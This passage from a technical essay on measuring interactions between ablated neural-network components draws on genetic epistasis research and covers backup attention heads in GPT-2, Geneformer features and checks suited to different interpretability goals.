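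In GPT-2 small, the known backups' effects grew after the name movers were removed. About 80% of that growth remained when the divisors were frozen, so rescaling accounts for roughly a fifth of it. Among the other heads, average growth fell below zero with the divisors frozen. An interaction that disappears when the divisors are frozen isn't evidence of a dedicated backup, but it still matters to anyone who plans to ablate the components, because the model will rescale its activations in normal use.

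Code that edits weights has to restore them before the next measurement. Suppose ablating A or B alone does 1 unit of damage, and ablating both does 2. If the code leaves A ablated while measuring B, B's damage appears to be 2 and the pair interaction is 2 − 1 − 2 = −1, as in an AND. The same mistake hides an OR, because ablating B alone appears to do all the damage and the interaction is zero. Restoring weights by adding back a subtracted value can also leave small rounding errors, so it's safer to copy the original weights from a saved version. Running the restored model after each ablation and checking that its output is identical to the original model's catches both errors.

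### Repeating the measurement

Before reporting an interaction, a researcher should repeat the measurement with these changes:

1. **Use another output scale.** Calculate the interaction in logits as well as in probability or loss. If it disappears in logits, report it as an effect of the curve. Rankings need the same check. When Gong and colleagues replaced their probability-weighted measure with a plain squared distance between logits, the AUROC for finding backups fell only from 0.941 to 0.905.
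2. **Use another replacement value.** Try a mean and activations from other inputs as well as zero. The size of a real interaction can change, as it does for a product of two activations, so look mainly at whether its sign and its rank among other pairs survive.
3. **Freeze the normalisation.** Save the divisors from the intact run and use them in all the ablated runs. Report the interaction both ways.
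4. **Use fresh inputs.** A search that keeps the largest interactions also selects the luckiest errors, so measure them again on inputs that played no part in the search. This won't expose an imperfectly measured variable, because the same bias will recur. Wood and colleagues replicated many of the retracted interactions before explaining them away. For features and probes, also repeat the test with a more accurate measure of the variable.
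5. **Compare matched random sets.** Choose other components with similar separate effects at similar depths and calculate their interactions in the same way. It's also worth testing each suspected component against many unrelated partners. When Hemani and colleagues did this with their markers, many had inflated test statistics across the whole genome, a sign that the problem lay in the measurement of the marker rather than in any particular pair.

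## Deciding when an additive account is enough

An interaction can pass all of these checks and still be too small to matter. Breeders select animals on additive genetic effects, and researchers estimate disease risk with additive genetic scores, although biologists know that genes interact. There are good reasons to leave those interactions out, but only some of them apply to neural networks.

### Why most genetic variance is additive

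Part of the evidence comes from twin correlations, which Hill and colleagues averaged across 86 human traits. The averages were 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins, the two-to-one ratio that purely additive effects would produce. Interactions and a shared environment shift this ratio in opposite directions, but Hill and colleagues think the two are unlikely to cancel exactly.

Their explanation is that most variants are either rare or very common. When a variant is rare, almost everyone has one copy or none, and a straight line always fits two points. The frequencies that favour interactions also contribute little variance, for the reasons given in the section on baselines. The table gives the additive share of genetic variance for several models, and its last column uses the U-shaped distribution of frequencies from an earlier section, for a population of 1,000.

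| Model | All frequencies one-half | U-shaped frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two genes is enough | 27% | 75% |
| Both of two genes are necessary | 57% | 76% |
| Any of 100 genes is enough | 0% | 0% |
| Most extreme of three published interactions from crosses | 0% | 42% |

Hill and colleagues reject models like the one with 100 genes because those models don't fit the observed resemblance between siblings. No comparable evidence rules out large groups of backups in a network.

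The argument also assumes symmetrical frequencies, meaning that a variant able to substitute for another is rare as often as it is common. Natural selection can break this symmetry by making favourable variants common. If every combination is favourable except a rare one, most of the variance is non-additive. A trained network with a backup is in the same position, because both components are present in the intact model and the behaviour fails only when both are missing.

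### Rare variants and polygenic scores

Rare, damaging variants provide a more direct test. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many common variants in one person. If a rare variant disrupts the same biology, we might expect the score to matter more, or less, in people who carry it.

Kingdom, Beaumont and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic modifiers of rare variants in monogenic developmental disorder loci*, studied 419,854 people. About 13% carried at least one probably damaging variant linked to developmental disorders, and these carriers did worse than non-carriers on a reasoning test with a 13-point scale. In both groups, people in the top fifth of polygenic scores for education did about one point better on the test than those in the bottom fifth. Kingdom and colleagues compared fifths of the population and didn't fit an interaction term, so they could have missed a small interaction.

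In *Polygenic background modifies penetrance of monogenic variants for tier 1 genomic conditions*, Fahed, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested for an interaction between polygenic score and carrying a harmful variant. An increase of one standard deviation in the score multiplied the odds of breast cancer by 1.44 in women with a harmful BRCA1 or BRCA2 variant and by 1.57 in other women, and the interaction was not significant (p = 0.94). For heart disease, the figures were 2.31 in carriers and 1.74 in non-carriers (p = 0.60). However, only 56 people in the heart disease comparison carried a relevant variant, and the confidence interval for the score's effect on their log-odds runs from a quarter to almost three times its effect in non-carriers.

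The largest test is more convincing. *Combinatorial effects of gene dosage, polygenic background and environment on complex traits* (Sacks, Klein and colleagues, 2026) combined data from 1,447,001 people and examined 32 large deletions and duplications of DNA. None had a significant interaction with polygenic scores for height or body-mass index after correction for multiple testing. *Rare genetic variants confer a high risk of ADHD* also reports nearly parallel risk lines for carriers and non-carriers. But the effects of individual variants could still depend on context. Sacks and colleagues found that people with a particular duplication on chromosome 16 tended to be shorter than average as children and taller than average as adults.

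Additivity also depends on the scale here. The effects of carrier status and the polygenic score add up in log-odds but interact strongly in probability. Fahed and colleagues estimated that going from the lowest to the highest percentile of the score adds 63 percentage points to the risk of breast cancer by age 75 for carriers, and 26 for non-carriers.

These studies can detect an interaction only if it changes the overall slope of the polygenic score. The score sums many effects, so a rare variant that strengthened some of them and weakened others could leave that slope unchanged. To run the same test on a network, a researcher can ablate one important component and check whether additive scores for the rest predict the output with the same slope as before. If they do, the component probably doesn't control the others as a group, but one of them could still be its backup.

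### Predicting a trait and changing it

Huang and Mackay argue against inferring gene action from variance shares, using simulations as well as the height data. They simulated traits from 1,000 variants whose effects were additive, dominant or products of pairs, then fitted all three kinds of model to each trait. Even the wrong model almost always captured more than 40% of the genetic variance. If capturing a large share were evidence of a mechanism, the same data would support all three mechanisms.

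They still recommend the additive model for predicting how relatives resemble each other and how a population responds to breeding, but explaining why a particular combination of variants makes someone ill requires knowing how the genes act. This is compatible with Hill and colleagues' argument, because their argument is about variance and allows for plenty of interaction between genes. The additive share is also not always high. In the yeast population with more than two parents, *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits* attributes 95–99% of trait variance to genetics but only 38–76% to additive effects.

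The editing simulation in *Beneath the surface of the sum* showed why this matters for interventions. When the interacting variants were rare, removing the variant with the largest trait-raising effect often backfired, and a few people ran out of variants to edit. Removing the pair with the largest interaction effect reliably lowered the trait. Both strategies generally worked when the variants covered the full range of frequencies.

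Even an additive model that fits well can get the direction of a variant's effect wrong for some people. Suppose a trait is the XOR of two independent variants, A and B, each present in 10% of people. An additive model explains 78% of the trait's variance and gives A a score of +0.8. Removing A lowers the trait from 1 to 0 in 90% of A's carriers. The other 10% also carry B, so removing A raises their trait from 0 to 1. Interventions on a network usually start from the intact model, and an average over random masks may describe that state badly.

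### Overlapping effects in a single-cell model

In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated each of 4,065 dictionary features in layer 5 of Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. The ablations produced 1,393,850 sizeable effects on features in three later layers. Eight of the 20 features with the most effects had no biological label, so a study limited to labelled features would have missed them.

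Kendiukhov ablated single features exhaustively but tested interactions on only 20 pairs of related features and eight triples, which combined features from layers 0, 5 and 11. The size of the joint effect divided by the sum of the sizes of the separate effects was typically 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples. Across 5,000 measurements of a triple's effect on a later feature, the joint effect was smaller than the sum in 94.1% and larger in 0.14%.

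The ratios don't support Kendiukhov's claims that the features are redundant and that the model has no logic gates that require several features at once. Features that back each other up would give a ratio above 1. A gate that needs all its inputs would give a low ratio, 1/2 for two features and 1/3 for three, so low ratios don't rule out such gates.

Chains of features could also explain the low ratios. In a companion paper, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Kendiukhov describes a DNA-damage feature in layer 0 that drives another in layer 5, which drives a cell-division feature in layer 17. Ablating the layer-0 feature lowers the cell-division feature by 2.30 standard deviations, and ablating the layer-5 feature lowers it by 2.66. If the layer-0 feature acts only through layer 5, ablating both would also lower it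 by about 2.66, and the ratio would be 2.66/(2.30 + 2.66), or 0.54.

The measurement could lower the ratios further. Once one ablation has switched off a later feature, a second ablation can't reduce that feature any more. And because the ratio ignores the direction of each effect, two effects that cancel each other also count as overlap.

Whatever the cause, single-feature scores overcount in this model. At a ratio of 0.59, the three scores add up to 1.7 times the joint effect. But they would undercount if measured by restoring features from a state where all three are ablated. If ablating each feature alone has an effect of 1, the ratios imply joint effects of 1.48 for a pair and 1.77 for a triple. Restoring one of the three ablated features would then recover only 0.29, while restoring all three would recover 1.77, about twice the sum of the separate gains.

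### Whether language models behave the same way

Language models show both patterns. The table gives the same ratio for groups of attention heads studied by Gong et al. and by Jain et al. It also includes a pair from *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which examines a transformer that classifies sprays of particles.

| Heads ablated | Joint effect divided by sum of separate effects |
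|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, three name movers and eight backups | 1.9 |
| GPT-2 small, random set of the same size | about 1 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, top six heads for sycophancy | 0.17–0.24 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, top ten heads, warmth mode | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, top ten heads, other two modes | 1.27–1.48 |
| Particle classifier, two heads in the first layer | 0.33 |

The Gemma ratios use KL divergence, so they are weak evidence about mechanisms, as are the same study's results for pairs of heads. But the ratios show how much the answer can change when a researcher ablates ten heads instead of six.

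In the particle classifier, removing one of the two heads must repair some of the damage from removing the other. Their separate effects add up to 2.24, so at least one of them is 1.12 or more, yet ablating both heads does only 0.73 of damage. Redundancy, the paper's own explanation, doesn't fit this result. A chain can't explain it either, since heads in the same layer don't feed each other.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) finds both patterns for a single ability, predicting a random sequence better the second time it appears. Removing the five heads that attend most strongly to the token to be copied eliminates only 3.6% of this improvement in GPT-2 large, but up to 63.7% in other models. In four models where removing those five heads alone matters, the separate effects of removing them and removing the rest of their group add up to well over the effect of removing the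 whole group. The Geneformer ratios are therefore a poor guide to language models, and researchers need to measure the joint effect of the specific components they are studying.

### Choosing checks by purpose

How much interaction an analyst can ignore depends on what the account is for. The limits in the table are practical suggestions, because neither field has an agreed threshold.

| Purpose | Checks needed | Tolerable error |
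|---|---|---|
| Predict outputs | New inputs and masks like those the account will have to predict | Typical error well below the change that would alter a decision |
| Rank components | Noising and denoising, and a second ablation rate | Changes of order within the shortlist, as long as no important component is left out |
| Remove a behaviour | Joint ablation, then a search for backups with the whole set removed | Remaining behaviour below a limit set in advance, for every kind of input |
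| Claim that a mechanism is absent | Joint ablation and joint restoration, and a test on a known mechanism | Largest effect the data allow is smaller than any that would matter |

An additive account can be good enough for predicting outputs even if it describes the mechanism incorrectly. A correlation of r between predicted and true outputs leaves a typical error of √(1 − r²) standard deviations. For the correlations of 0.89 and 0.65 that Shah and colleagues found, the typical errors are 0.46 and 0.76 standard deviations. If the output's standard deviation is 0.5 logits and only a change of 2 logits would alter a decision, either error is acceptable. The analyst should also look at the largest errors, because an OR causes rare but large ones.

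Shah and colleagues also used their additive scores to correct a classifier's mistakes or make it forget a class, by choosing which components to ablate. Such an edit is an intervention, so it needs its own test on the edited model, even if the scores predict the effects of random ablations well.

**Ranking components.** Overcounting does little harm to a ranking if it affects all components about equally. Geneformer's eight triples had ratios between 0.55 and 0.67, so a single correction factor would remove most of the error in their totals. A shortlist based on single scores can still consist mostly of components from one chain. To cover a behaviour with few components, it is better to choose each new one by how much the damage increases when it is ablated along with those already chosen.

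When the goal is to remove a behaviour, missing a single route can leave it intact, and ablating an unnecessary component may harm other abilities. The analyst therefore has to ablate the whole set of components together and compare the result with control sets. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports that ablating 443 of Pythia-2.8B's 1,024 heads destroyed 97.1% of the model's improvement on repeated sequences. Ablating 443 of the remaining heads destroyed only 2.9%, so the number of heads ablated doesn't explain the damage. But ablating a control set matched by layer, which shared 222 heads with the original set, destroyed 90.5%, so many of the original 443 may be unnecessary.

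As in the search for rare routes, the analyst should then test about 300 random inputs from each context that might use a different route. Random testing gives much less assurance against someone deliberately searching for an input that still works.

Low scores for single features can't show that a mechanism is absent, and joint ablations from the intact model aren't always enough either. Kendiukhov measured all eight combinations of each triple of features, which is enough to look for a gate that needs all three. If all three start out ablated, such a gate stays off until the last one is restored. A chain of features gives the same result, so telling the two apart takes further runs that hold the later features in the chain at their clean values.

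The procedure should also find a known mechanism, such as the name movers' backups. The claim should cover only the combinations tested. For example, 20 single ablations and 190 pair ablations can support the claim that no two of 20 components have an interaction above 0.1 logits in the intact model, on the inputs tested. They can't rule out a backup that takes over only when three of the components are missing.
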